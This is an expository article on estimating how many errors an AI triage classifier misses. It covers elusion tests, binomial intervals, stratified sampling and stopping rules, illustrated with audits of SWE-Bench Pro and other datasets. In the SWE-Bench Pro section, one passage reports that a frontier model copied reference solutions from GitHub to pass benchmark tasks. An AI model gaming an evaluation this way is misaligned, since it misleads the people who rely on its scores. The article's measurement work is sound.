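When overlap fails for part of the data, *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses weighting for the part that had some chance of being observed and bounds for the rest. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) does something similar to estimate how well papers and reviewers would match under a different assignment rule. For matches that the data cannot cover, it fills in the lowest possible rating, then the highest, and reports both results. In AI triage, the uncovered part is all the unflagged outputs, so this method again gives a recall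 of anywhere from 0.46% to 100%.

### Retraining on selective labels

Graders' verdicts are also convenient training data for the next version of the classifier. Researchers call such data selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which cases got a label. A court, for instance, learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases the defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in laboratory testing, hiring, lending, financial auditing and content moderation. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

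In court data, a judge may have reacted to something in the courtroom that no record mentions, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses. Triage avoids this problem because a recorded score alone decides which outputs graders see. But judges often disagree, so one of two similar defendants may be released and the other detained, while a fixed threshold treats all outputs with the same score the same way. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. This can happen with a hard threshold because unreviewed outputs have no comparable outputs with labels, even though the developer knows exactly why they went unreviewed.

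Suppose the 4,500 caught errors in the running example are invented citations and the 500 missed ones are wrong unit conversions. If the developer retrains the classifier on the 20,000 verdicts, it may get better at spotting invented citations, but it will have no examples of wrong conversions to learn from. Adding the unflagged outputs to the training data as presumed correct would be worse, because they include the 500 wrong conversions.

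Testing the new version on verdicts held back from training would not reveal the gap, because the only errors in that test set are ones the old version had flagged. If the new version flagged 95% of them, the developer might report a recall of 95%. But if it still missed every wrong conversion, it would flag about 4,275 of the 5,000 errors, a recall of 85.5%.

Suppose an update to the model that writes the outputs raises the number of wrong conversions from 500 to 5,000. The classifier still flags 20,000 outputs, and graders still find 4,500 errors, all of them invented citations. Recall falls from 90% to 47%, but precision remains 22.5% and the monthly report looks the same.

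### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In each task, a model must change a software project, and hidden tests then check the result. The filter analyzed each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it.

Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249. The difference shows that verdicts on flagged items can be uncertain. Both counts also leave out any broken tasks among the other 445, and OpenAI's account describes no review of those.

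OpenAI divided both counts by all 731 tasks, which gave 27.4% and 34.1%, and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The Decoder used that figure in its headline, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Dividing by 731 assumes that all 445 unflagged tasks are sound. Without that assumption, anywhere from 249 to 694 tasks could be broken on the engineers' count, or 34% to 95% of the benchmark. On the agent-assisted count, the range is 27% to 88%.

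Neither end of the range is likely. The table shows how the engineers' total would change with the fault rate among the 445:

| Fault rate among unflagged tasks | Broken tasks | Share of benchmark | Filter's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 249 | 34% | 100% |
| 3% | 262 | 36% | 95% |
| 10% | 294 | 40% | 85% |
| 30% | 383 | 52% | 65% |
| 100% | 694 | 95% | 36% |

Land and Bikel found wrong or indefensible answers in 3% of unflagged questions, but they studied other benchmarks and used another filter. If 10% of the unflagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, about 40% of the whole benchmark would be, well above OpenAI's estimate. The SWE-Bench Pro filter's precision was 87% by the engineers' count, but this is little reassurance, because a filter with so few false alarms may have had a strict threshold and low recall, like the activation probe on Llama's MATH answers.

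A model's success on a task also doesn't show that the task is sound. The tests may be so weak that an incomplete solution passes, or the model may have found the answer elsewhere. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

OpenAI had used a similar design on an older benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Between 16% and 89% of the benchmark's 500 tasks could therefore be faulty, depending on how many of the 362 unreviewed tasks are. Here OpenAI gave the rate for the reviewed tasks but did not estimate the rate for the whole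 benchmark.

Looking at failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI judges check every task in SWE-bench Verified for tests that require details the instructions don't specify. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those systems solved. Tests that are too weak instead let incorrect solutions pass, which leaves fewer failures to investigate.

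### A random draw and two full reviews

An independent audit from February 2026, five months before OpenAI's, drew 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random. OpenAI later left 445 of the benchmark's 731 tasks unflagged, so the sample should include about 61 of those. The most common fault the audit reported was weak tests. In one task, users should have been able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. OpenAI's engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and its agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. If OpenAI's filter depended heavily on failed attempts, it would have tended to miss such faults, because weak tests let incorrect solutions pass.

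The random draw avoids the filter's blind spots, but the reviewer was Anthropic's Claude rather than a team of engineers. The audit used a method similar to one that jonathanpgabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* had applied to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. There, Claude Opus 4.5 read each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and rated how well the tests covered the task from 1 to 5. It rated 15 tasks 3 or lower, which counted as real problems. In a manual check, two of these were judged false alarms and three were left undecided. *Every Benchmark is Broken* calls the tasks rated 4 or 5 "generally fine" but gives no count of errors among them.

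For SWE-Bench Pro, the audit also checked for tests that were too strict. But the two audits' results are not directly comparable, because a low rating for test coverage is a different standard from OpenAI's verdict that a task is broken. OpenAI had people review tasks that a filter had selected, while the independent audit used AI to review tasks selected at random. Human review of a random sample of the 445 would have provided the missing number.

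Dan and colleagues went through all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 (66%). OpenAI's filter flagged only 286 tasks, so at least 194 of the 480 must be among the 445 it didn't flag. However, 223 of the 480 needed changes only to their grading files, such as running fewer irrelevant tests, and OpenAI's reviewers might not have called all of those tasks broken. The other 257 could all be among the 286 flagged tasks.

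Dan and colleagues' own triage is more informative. Their last two AI audits flagged 200 tasks, which engineers checked, and a final review then covered the whole set. That review corrected 94 instructions that had left out a requirement the hidden tests enforced. At most 17 of these belonged to flagged tasks, so at least 77 of the 531 unflagged tasks, or about 15%, had this fault. Some of the omissions may have been too minor for OpenAI to call the task broken, and it used a different filter. Still, the result makes a 10% fault rate among OpenAI's 445 tasks plausible.

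Aggarwal and Hu also ran their two judges on all 731 tasks, looking only for overly strict tests. Both judges flagged 258 tasks, or 35%. In a separate check on 45 tasks known to have the fault, they flagged 35, a recall of 78%. But those 45 came from public reports and earlier audits, so the check is weak evidence about faults that nobody had noticed. Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could measure false alarms only on SWE-bench Verified, where the judges flagged 4% of sound tasks. All 258 flagged tasks could be among OpenAI's 286, or many could be among the other 445. Comparing the two lists would show which of the 445 the judges flagged, so that engineers could check those first.

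## Random audits of the unflagged outputs

The simplest way to estimate how many errors the classifier missed is to have graders read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Random sampling gives every unflagged output a known chance of review, which a fixed threshold does not. Lawyers call this an elusion test. During discovery, when each side in a lawsuit hands over its relevant documents, they use it to check the documents their software classified as irrelevant.

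Lawyers can greatly underestimate how many relevant documents their searches miss. Cormack and Grossman's *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which legal teams believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had actually found 20%.

### From a sample to an estimate of recall

Suppose the developer in the running example can afford 10,000 extra reviews. The audit then goes as follows:

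1. The developer fixes the threshold and lists the 980,000 outputs below it.
2. A random number generator picks 10,000 of them, each with the same chance of selection.
3. Graders judge these outputs by the standard they used for the flagged ones. Suppose they find five errors.
4. The estimated false omission rate is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%.
5. Scaled up to 980,000 outputs, that is about 490 missed errors, so estimated recall is 90%, as in the earlier weighting example.

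Another random 10,000 might have contained two errors or nine, so the estimate needs an interval. The usual choice is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the error rate p at which a sample of n outputs would contain x errors or fewer only 5% of the time:

sum over k from 0 to x of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. If the audit finds five errors in 10,000 outputs, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.105%, so there could be about 1,030 missed errors and recall could be as low as 81%. A developer that wants a range rather than a minimum allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which gives a recall of 80% to 97%.

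If the sample contains no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors fails here because it gives an interval from zero to zero.

In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain no errors about 60% of the time, even though there are 500 errors among the unflagged outputs. When a sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate. At that rate, triage could have missed up to 2,940 errors, and its recall could be as low as 60%.

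Small audits are better at detecting a sharp rise in missed errors. The earlier model update raised missed errors from 500 to 5,000 without changing precision. After that update, a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain about five errors, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1%.

### How large the sample must be

The table shows what audits of different sizes would establish in the running example. In every row except the second, the number of errors found is close to the most likely result.

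| Outputs audited | Errors found | Estimated recall | Most missed errors | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 2,940 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 82% | 4,640 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 88% | 1,520 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 90% | 1,030 | 81% |
| 25,500 | 13 | 90% | 794 | 85% |
| 100,000 | 51 | 90% | 630 | 88% |

To show that recall is at least 85%, the developer must show that the unflagged outputs contain no more than 794 errors, a rate of 0.081%. A random sample of about 3,700 outputs with no errors would be enough, but if there are 500 missed errors, a sample of that size would contain none only 15% of the time. The realistic plan in that case is to audit about 25,500 outputs, more than the 20,000 that were flagged, and expect to find 13 errors.

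Even this plan succeeds only 57% of the time, because the sample may well contain 14 errors or more. An 80% chance of success requires about 46,000 reviews. The number is so high because the relative width of the interval depends mainly on how many errors graders find, and they find about one per 2,000 outputs.

Standard sample-size calculators hide this problem. Given a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of five percentage points, they return about 384 items for any large collection. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a case with 100,000 unreviewed documents. Reviewers read a random 383 and find five relevant ones, so between 0.4% and 3% of the unreviewed documents, or 400 to 3,000, are relevant.

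With the same sample and the same result, recall is between 91% and 99% if the reviewers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if they had found only 4,000, a range too wide to be much use. In the running example, a sample of 384 would contain no errors 82% of the time, and that result would be consistent with a recall as low as 37%.

The article recommends starting from the recall the audit must demonstrate. With 4,000 relevant documents found and a target of 75%, the reviewers can have missed at most 1,333, which is 1.33% of the unreviewed documents. If they expect about 0.65% of the unreviewed documents to be relevant, they need to sample 1,078 and find no more than seven relevant ones. In the article's example they find three, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. The same method requires 25,500 reviews in the running example, mainly because missed errors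 there are about 13 times rarer.

Auditing a benchmark often takes much less work, because the sets are small and faults are common. OpenAI's filter left 445 SWE-Bench Pro tasks unflagged. If engineers checked a random 60 of them and found six broken, they could estimate that between 17 and 91 of the 445 are broken. Including the 249 broken tasks the engineers found among the flagged ones, the broken share of the benchmark would be between 36% and 47%, compared with 34% to 95% without the sample.

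### Sampling the remainder or the whole set

An auditor can also sample from all the outputs, flagged and unflagged, and calculate what share of the errors in the sample the classifier had flagged. Lawyers call this the direct method. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* explains that estimating this share to within five percentage points takes about 400 relevant documents. To find that many, reviewers have to read 400 / prevalence documents, which is 80,000 in the running example.

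e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”* (2015) calls the direct method "unworkable and very costly" for collections with few relevant documents. It also quotes an article by Grossman and Cormack that accepts the method as statistically sound but describes it as burdensome in such collections.

Some lawyers proposed saving work by estimating the two parts of recall separately, with about 385 random documents for each. At 1% prevalence, a sample of that size contains about four relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack simulated such methods, and according to Dimm the estimates were often wrong by 25 percentage points or more. Dimm argues in *eRecall* that calculating recall from elusion takes as many reviews as the direct method for the same certainty. The calculation combines two uncertain numbers, the total number of relevant documents and the number missed.

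A developer whose graders read every flagged output has an advantage here, because it knows the number of caught errors and has to estimate only the missed ones. Let n be the number of outputs sampled, and suppose the review rate is small enough to ignore. The variance of the recall estimate is then approximately

direct method: recall × (1 − recall) / (n × prevalence)

elusion test: recall² × (1 − recall) / (n × prevalence)

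For equal certainty, the elusion test therefore needs the direct method's sample size multiplied by recall. At 90% recall it saves only 10% of the reviews, so Dimm's argument almost holds. At 50% recall it saves half. In the running example, showing that recall is at least 85% would take about 30,000 reviews with the direct method, compared with 25,500 with the elusion test.

The direct method may be worth the difference because it samples the whole set, so a change in the graders' standard affects both flagged and unflagged outputs. In an elusion test, graders who know that every output has already passed the classifier may become more lenient, and all of that leniency raises the estimated recall.

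Online platforms also sample content regardless of whether their classifiers flagged it. YouTube estimates its violative view rate, the share of all views that went to videos that break its rules, by sending a sample of videos to reviewers. This rate is a prevalence weighted by views, so to estimate recall, YouTube would also have to record which rule-breaking videos in the sample its classifiers had caught.

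### Errors that an elusion test cannot reach

An elusion test covers only the items nobody has read. In a lawsuit, reviewers may also have read a relevant document and marked it irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, gives an invented case with five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Relevant in the audit sample | Estimated relevant documents |
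|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who samples only the unread documents would accept the 250,000 as correct and report a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. The elusion figure of 2% is correct in both calculations.

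Forrest chose drastic error rates, but real reviews can have similar gaps. He cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample contained no relevant documents and the software reported 100% recall. An expert who reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the software had sorted it, put recall at 64%. Reviewers' mistakes accounted for the difference. Forrest also reports that courts in the Uber sexual assault litigation and the insulin pricing litigation rejected defendants' plans to rely on an elusion sample alone. He has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, so he isn't neutral, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his view of the cases.

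In AI triage, the corresponding errors are among the 15,500 flagged outputs that graders dismissed as false alarms. If graders were wrong about 3% of them, 465 more errors would get through, almost as many as the classifier missed.

### Stopping when recall is high enough

Often a developer only needs to decide whether recall is high enough to stop reviewing, not to estimate it. The test that needs the fewest reviews is to accept the result if a random sample of the remainder contains no errors. Dimm calculates that about 12 divided by the prevalence is enough reviews to guard against a recall below 70%. In the running example, that is about 2,500 reviews instead of 80,000.

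But the test also rejects most good classifiers. A classifier needs recall above 94% to have a better than even chance of passing, and the one in the running example, with a recall of 90%, would pass only 29% of the time.

A developer that fails the test will be tempted to retrain the classifier a little and try again. With the worse classifier from earlier, which misses 2,500 of the 5,000 errors, a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain no errors about 8% of the time. If retraining achieved nothing and the developer drew a fresh sample after each attempt, the chance of at least one error-free sample in ten tries would be 56%.

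Dimm designed a procedure that allows several looks at the data without this problem. Graders review a sample from the whole set until they have found 25 errors. If the classifier flagged at least 24 of them, the developer accepts the result, and if it flagged 14 or fewer, the developer rejects it. Anything in between leads to a larger sample containing 50 errors, with tighter limits, and then if necessary to samples containing 100, 200 and finally 400. Dimm chose the limits so that the whole sequence accepts a classifier with recall below 70% at most 2.5% of the time. For a classifier with 90% recall, graders have to find about 50 errors on average, which takes roughly 10,000 reviews at the running example's prevalence.

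*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) deals with searches that have no fixed threshold. Reviewers read documents in the order the software suggests, the software learns from their verdicts, and someone has to decide when to stop. A common rule is to stop as soon as the estimated recall reaches the target. This rule is biased because the search tends to stop when luck has made the estimate too high.

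They demonstrate the bias with a collection in which every document is relevant. Suppose a team wants 50% recall, sets aside ten random documents, and stops when its search has reached five of them. Their formula gives an average recall of about 45% at that point.

Their remedy, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound rule, fixes the stopping point before the search begins. For a recall of 80% with 95% confidence, it works like this in AI triage. Graders read random outputs from the whole set until they have found r errors, and the classifier learns nothing about which ones these are. Graders then read down the classifier's ranking and stop when they have come across j of the r errors. The number j is the smallest for which

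sum over k from 0 to j − 1 of C(r, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(r − k) ≥ 0.95

With 14 errors in the sample, graders must have seen all 14. If they had seen less than 80% of all errors, the chance of having seen all 14 would be below 0.8^14, or 4.4%. In larger samples, they can miss a few. The review counts below are for the running example's prevalence of 0.5%.

| Errors in the sample | Errors to find before stopping | Reviews to build the sample | Upper limit on recall at the stop |
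|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 2,800 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 6,000 | 98.8% |
| 158 | 135 | 31,600 | 89.8% |
| 457 | 380 | 91,400 | 86.0% |

All four rows guarantee the same minimum recall, but Lewis and colleagues show that larger samples often save work, because a small sample can send reviewers far down the ranking to find its last few items. In the running example, the last 1% of errors lie below the 200,000th output. With a sample of 14 errors, there is a 13% chance that at least one lies that far down, and graders would then have to read more than 200,000 outputs. With a sample of 30, they can leave two unfound, and the chance of having to read that many falls to 0.3%. The larger sample requires 3,200 extra reviews.

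Tests on Reuters news stories showed the same effect. For one topic, the largest amount of reading required in any of 100 repetitions was 14 times as high with 14 relevant stories in the sample as with 30. For stories about Algeria, the smallest sample required the least reading overall. The classifier found every relevant story quickly, and each relevant story in the random sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones.

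An earlier rule by Cormack and Grossman sets aside ten relevant documents and stops when the search has found all ten. They proved that this gives at least 70% recall with 95% reliability. Lewis and colleagues show that the rule is a special case of their own and guarantees slightly more than 74% recall. They also point out that a single grading mistake can undermine any rule that requires finding every item in the sample. If graders wrongly include a correct output among the ten errors, the classifier may rank it near the bottom, and the graders will then read almost everything before they reach it.

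### Two AI audits with misleading denominators

Some researchers who audit unflagged AI outputs measure the false omission rate but call it the false negative rate. The false omission rate is missed errors divided by all unflagged outputs, while the false negative rate, which equals one minus recall, is missed errors divided by all errors.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 44,588 posts by AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku flagged 9,601 of them as revealing personal information about an agent's owner. The researchers checked a random 361 of the 34,987 unflagged posts and found six disclosures. They report this as a false negative rate of 1.7%, but six out of 361 is a false omission rate.

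Their counts allow an estimate of the real false negative rate. Scaled up, the six disclosures represent about 580 missed ones. The researchers also checked 600 flagged posts. Real disclosures made up 88.0% of those Haiku had flagged with high confidence and 58.9% of those it had flagged with medium confidence. Those rates imply that Haiku caught about 7,470 disclosures and missed about 7% of the total. Allowing for chance in the sample of 361, the missed share is between about 3% and 14%.

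The main analysis counts only high-confidence flags, which leaves out about 32% of disclosures. Luo and colleagues chose this stricter threshold to get a conservative figure, and they report that 14.0% of posts reveal something about the owner. Their validation data suggest about 18%. Although the 1.7% has the wrong name, their sensitivity analysis used it correctly, as the chance that an unflagged post is a disclosure. A reader could still take it to mean that the classifier finds 98.3% of disclosures.

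The second case comes from Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, a method for building tests of document search. Language models filter out flawed facts and questions, and eight researchers checked 480 of the filters' decisions. Adding up the two filters gives these counts:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the filter | 130 | 110 | 240 |
| Passed by the filter | 20 | 220 | 240 |
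| Total | 150 | 330 | 480 |

Cho and Lee highlight that only 20 of the 480 items (4.2%) were false negatives. That share is correct, but it mostly reflects how many sound items the sample contains. The filters missed 13.3% of the 150 flawed items, and 8.3% of the 240 items they passed were flawed (the false omission rate). The paper does give recall for each filter separately, 89.6% and 83.6%.

Those recall figures are also limited because Cho and Lee chose equal numbers of passed and rejected items. That choice need not distort precision or the false omission rate, since each concerns only one of the two groups, but recall combines the groups and so depends on their real sizes. If the filters rejected half of all items in normal use, the pooled recall would be 87%, as in the sample. If they rejected only 10%, the same verdicts from the eight researchers would give a recall of 42% under the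 earlier formula.

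## Spending audit reviews where missed errors are likely

A random audit spreads its reviews evenly over the unflagged outputs. In the running example, about 82% of the reviews would go to outputs ranked below 200,000, where only one in 16,000 contains an error. The developer has a score for every output, so it can sample more heavily where errors are more likely and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

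### A separate sampling rate for each band

The 980,000 unflagged outputs fall into the three score bands that showed the rising price of recall. In stratified sampling, the developer draws a separate random sample from each band (each stratum) and scales each result up to the size of its own band:

estimated missed errors = sum over bands of N × x / n

N is the number of outputs in the band, n is the number graders review, and x is the number of errors they find. Scaling each band separately keeps the estimate unbiased. If graders found nine errors in 3,000 reviews, mostly in the most suspicious band, and the developer applied that overall rate to the whole remainder, it would report 2,940 missed errors instead of about 500.

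The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, depends on how the developer divides the reviews. With p as a band's error rate,

standard error² = sum over bands of N² × p × (1 − p) / n

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the division that minimises this sum. Neyman allocation gives each band reviews in proportion to N × √(p × (1 − p)). For rare errors, the sampling rate rises with the square root of the error rate. The middle band below has 15 times the error rate of the lowest band, but graders read only about four times as large a share of it.

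| Rank by score | Outputs | Errors | Reviews, even sampling | Reviews, Neyman allocation | Errors graders can expect to find | Each error found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,001 to 40,000 | 20,000 | 300 | 61 | 534 | 8 | 37 |
| 40,001 to 200,000 | 160,000 | 150 | 490 | 1,076 | 1 | 149 |
| 200,001 to 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 50 | 2,449 | 1,390 | 0.09 | 576 |

The last two columns refer to Neyman allocation. A simple random sample of 3,000 gives an average estimate of 500 missed errors, with a standard error of about 404. Such a sample contains only one or two errors on average, and 22% of the time it contains none. Neyman allocation cuts the standard error to about 249. A simple random sample would need about 7,900 reviews to match that.

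Almost all of the gain comes from sampling the bands at different rates. If the developer divided the outputs into bands but sampled every band at the same rate, the standard error would be 402. The exact rates matter much less. With 1,000 reviews in each band, the standard error would be 264, close to the minimum.

### A chance of selection for every output

Instead of using bands, the developer can give each output its own chance of selection, as long as it records that chance and selects at random. The inverse-probability weighting described earlier, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, then gives the estimate.

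The estimator is unbiased because each output with an error adds one to the estimate on average. If such an output has a chance π of selection, it adds 1/π when the developer selects it and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1. The expected total is therefore the true number of errors. Inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the weights depend only on the selection chances the developer chose.

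The argument fails if π is zero, because errors with no chance of selection add nothing to the estimate. If the developer skipped the lowest band, the estimate would average 450 instead of 500. It would still average 450 even if that band contained 5,000 errors.

In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) used these weights to make it cheaper to test how well language models spot money laundering. The full dataset had about a million synthetic bank transactions, of which 1,251 (0.12%) were illicit. They kept all the illicit transactions and sampled 2,502 legitimate ones, giving every legitimate transaction some chance of selection. Without the weights, seven open-weight models had a precision of 32% to 34% on this subset. With the weights, their precision was about 0.12%, roughly what a model would get by flagging every transaction.

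Nitarach and colleagues also tested two conventional classifiers on this data set and another. They sampled most heavily from the legitimate transactions that a different classifier rated as suspicious. The typical error in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when every legitimate transaction was equally likely to be sampled. But the 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide on average, so although the estimates were close to the true values, nobody could have known that from a single sample. Unlike an auditor, the researchers knew in advance which transactions were illicit, so they could include every one and calculate recall exactly.

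### The lowest band

Neyman allocation gives the lowest band of the running example about 1,390 reviews, the most of any band. In 92% of audits, those reviews find no errors. When that happens, the band could still contain up to about 1,700 errors by the rule of three, more than three times the true number in the whole remainder.

A typical audit would find eight errors in the top band, one in the middle band and none in the lowest, for an estimate of about 450 missed errors. The developer would calculate the standard error from the same results, and the lowest band would add nothing to it because a band without errors appears to have no variation. The developer would therefore report a standard error of about 180 instead of 249. In about one audit in twelve, graders find an error in the lowest band, and that error adds 576 to the estimate.

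Assuming that the lowest band has a lower error rate than the middle one doesn't help much, because the middle band's upper limit, after one error in 1,076 reviews, is 0.44%, about twice the limit that the rule of three gives for the lowest band. Lowering the limit by reading more outputs would take many reviews. Graders would have to read 4,800 outputs from the lowest band without finding an error to show that it contains no more than 500 errors, and 48,000 to show that it contains no more than 50.

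The reviews would still reveal a sharp rise in missed errors, as a small random audit would. If a model update put another 4,500 errors in the lowest band, the 1,390 reviews would find about eight of them.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, faced the same difficulty with 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. A language model had flagged postings that offered remote work, and Farahat wanted to find the remote jobs it had missed. The largest group was 28,500 unflagged postings with no remote-work keyword in their text. An early round of the audit found no remote jobs in this group, but the upper limit on their share was still 3.3%, or about 940 postings. That many missed jobs would be enough to shift by 0.03 to 0.08 one of the study's main results, an estimated pay difference of about 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. After 336 reviews had found no remote jobs, the limit was 0.9%, or about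 250 postings.

Farahat's groups were based on the flag, the job's industry and experience level, and the presence of a keyword. An auditor can form strata from anything recorded for every output, which helps when the classifier gives low scores to a whole type of error. In the running example, if the classifier were likely to miss wrong unit conversions, the developer could put all low-scoring outputs that convert units in their own band and sample that band heavily.

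### Error rates that the developer has to guess

Neyman allocation requires the error rate of each band, which the audit is supposed to estimate. The usual solution is to get rough rates from a pilot sample first. Suppose the developer reads 150 outputs from each band and finds two errors in the top band and none in the others, which is the most likely result. If the developer treats the zeros as the true error rates, the formula assigns all of the remaining 2,550 reviews to the top band. The standard error of the whole audit would then be about 655, much larger than for a simple random sample.

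Where the pilot finds no errors, Farahat avoids this by entering the upper limit from the rule of three instead of zero. For 150 reviews, that limit is 2%. In the running example, about 82% of the remaining reviews would then go to the lowest band, 16% to the middle and 2% to the top, and the standard error would be about 300. This allocation loses a third of the advantage over random sampling because 150 reviews are too few to show that the lowest band has a lower error rate than the middle one.

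The best way to divide the reviews also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Suppose graders had read none of the flagged outputs and had 3,000 reviews to divide between the two sides of the threshold. The optimal division would assign about 38% of the reviews to flagged outputs for estimating the total number of errors, but only about 6% for estimating recall, because recall in this example is far more sensitive to uncertainty about the number of missed errors than about the number of caught ones.

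Farahat's study of how much more remote jobs pay shows this kind of choice in real data. The model's labels gave a gap of about 9%, which both kinds of labelling mistake could distort. The model had very few false alarms, with about 95% precision judged by the postings' text, so a reviewer who checked only flagged postings would have approved it. But it had missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote, and the missed jobs paid more than the caught ones. Their postings were often long and mentioned remote work only once. If the employers' markings are correct, the true gap was about 16%. Removing the false alarms from the labels left the estimate at about 8%, while removing the misses raised it to about 17%.

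An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of mistake causes more of the distortion, so Farahat's procedure begins with a pilot review of both flagged and unflagged items. It uses the pilot to estimate how much of the distortion comes from each kind of mistake, then assigns the second round of reviews to the side responsible. In the LinkedIn data, the procedure attributed 91% of the distortion to misses after the first 350 postings, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%, so the next reviews belonged among the unflagged postings. When Farahat improved the labels with a simple rule about job locations, the share due to misses fell to about half, and the procedure divided the reviews between both sides.

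The diagnosis can also fail when the pilot contains too few misses. In a simulation with many false alarms and few misses, a pilot of 400 records contained only four misses and gave no clear answer, while a pilot of 1,500 correctly directed the second round to the flagged records. The problem is worse in the running example, where 1,500 random unflagged outputs would contain less than one missed error on average. A pilot there would show that misses are rare, but not what they have in common.

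### A weak score on Pali translations

Stratification helps only if the score separates bands with different error rates. Suppose a weaker classifier left the same 500 missed errors split 30, 120 and 350 across the three bands. The top band would still have more than three times the error rate of the lowest. But even perfect Neyman allocation would reduce the standard error only from 404 to 400, because most outputs would have nearly the same error rate.

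*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) examines 46,479 English translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhism. Three language models each translated the same 15,493 passages. Metzger ranked the translations by a preliminary risk score that combined how unusual the Pali was, how much a translation differed from the other two, and how far it was from the original in a numerical representation of meaning. He then took the 500 riskiest translations and 500 from each of five lower-risk groups.

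| Risk group | Translations | Major errors among the 500 checked | Estimated major errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20% to 40% | 9,296 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40% to 60% | 9,296 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60% to 80% | 9,296 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 1.8% | 167 |

The weighted total is 1,362.6 major errors, or 2.9% of all translations, with an interval from 2.3% to 3.5%. The unweighted rate in the sample was 6.9%. The top 500 translations contain only about a tenth of the major errors. A team that reviewed the riskiest 20% would miss about 60% of the major errors.

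The estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 3,000. Based on the published rates, and ignoring small corrections for the size of the collection, the standard error is roughly 147 errors for Metzger's design and 143 for a simple random sample. Neyman allocation would have given the top group about 90 reviews instead of 500, but would have reduced the standard error only to 136. Metzger oversampled the top group to find enough errors to compare risk scores, rather than to estimate a total, and that group supplied 140 of the 207 major errors in the sample.

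The weights can't correct mistakes in the labels either. The "major errors" are majority votes of three models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a human translation for reference. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations as a check. He chose many of them because they were difficult or disputed, so they don't give a second estimate of the total.

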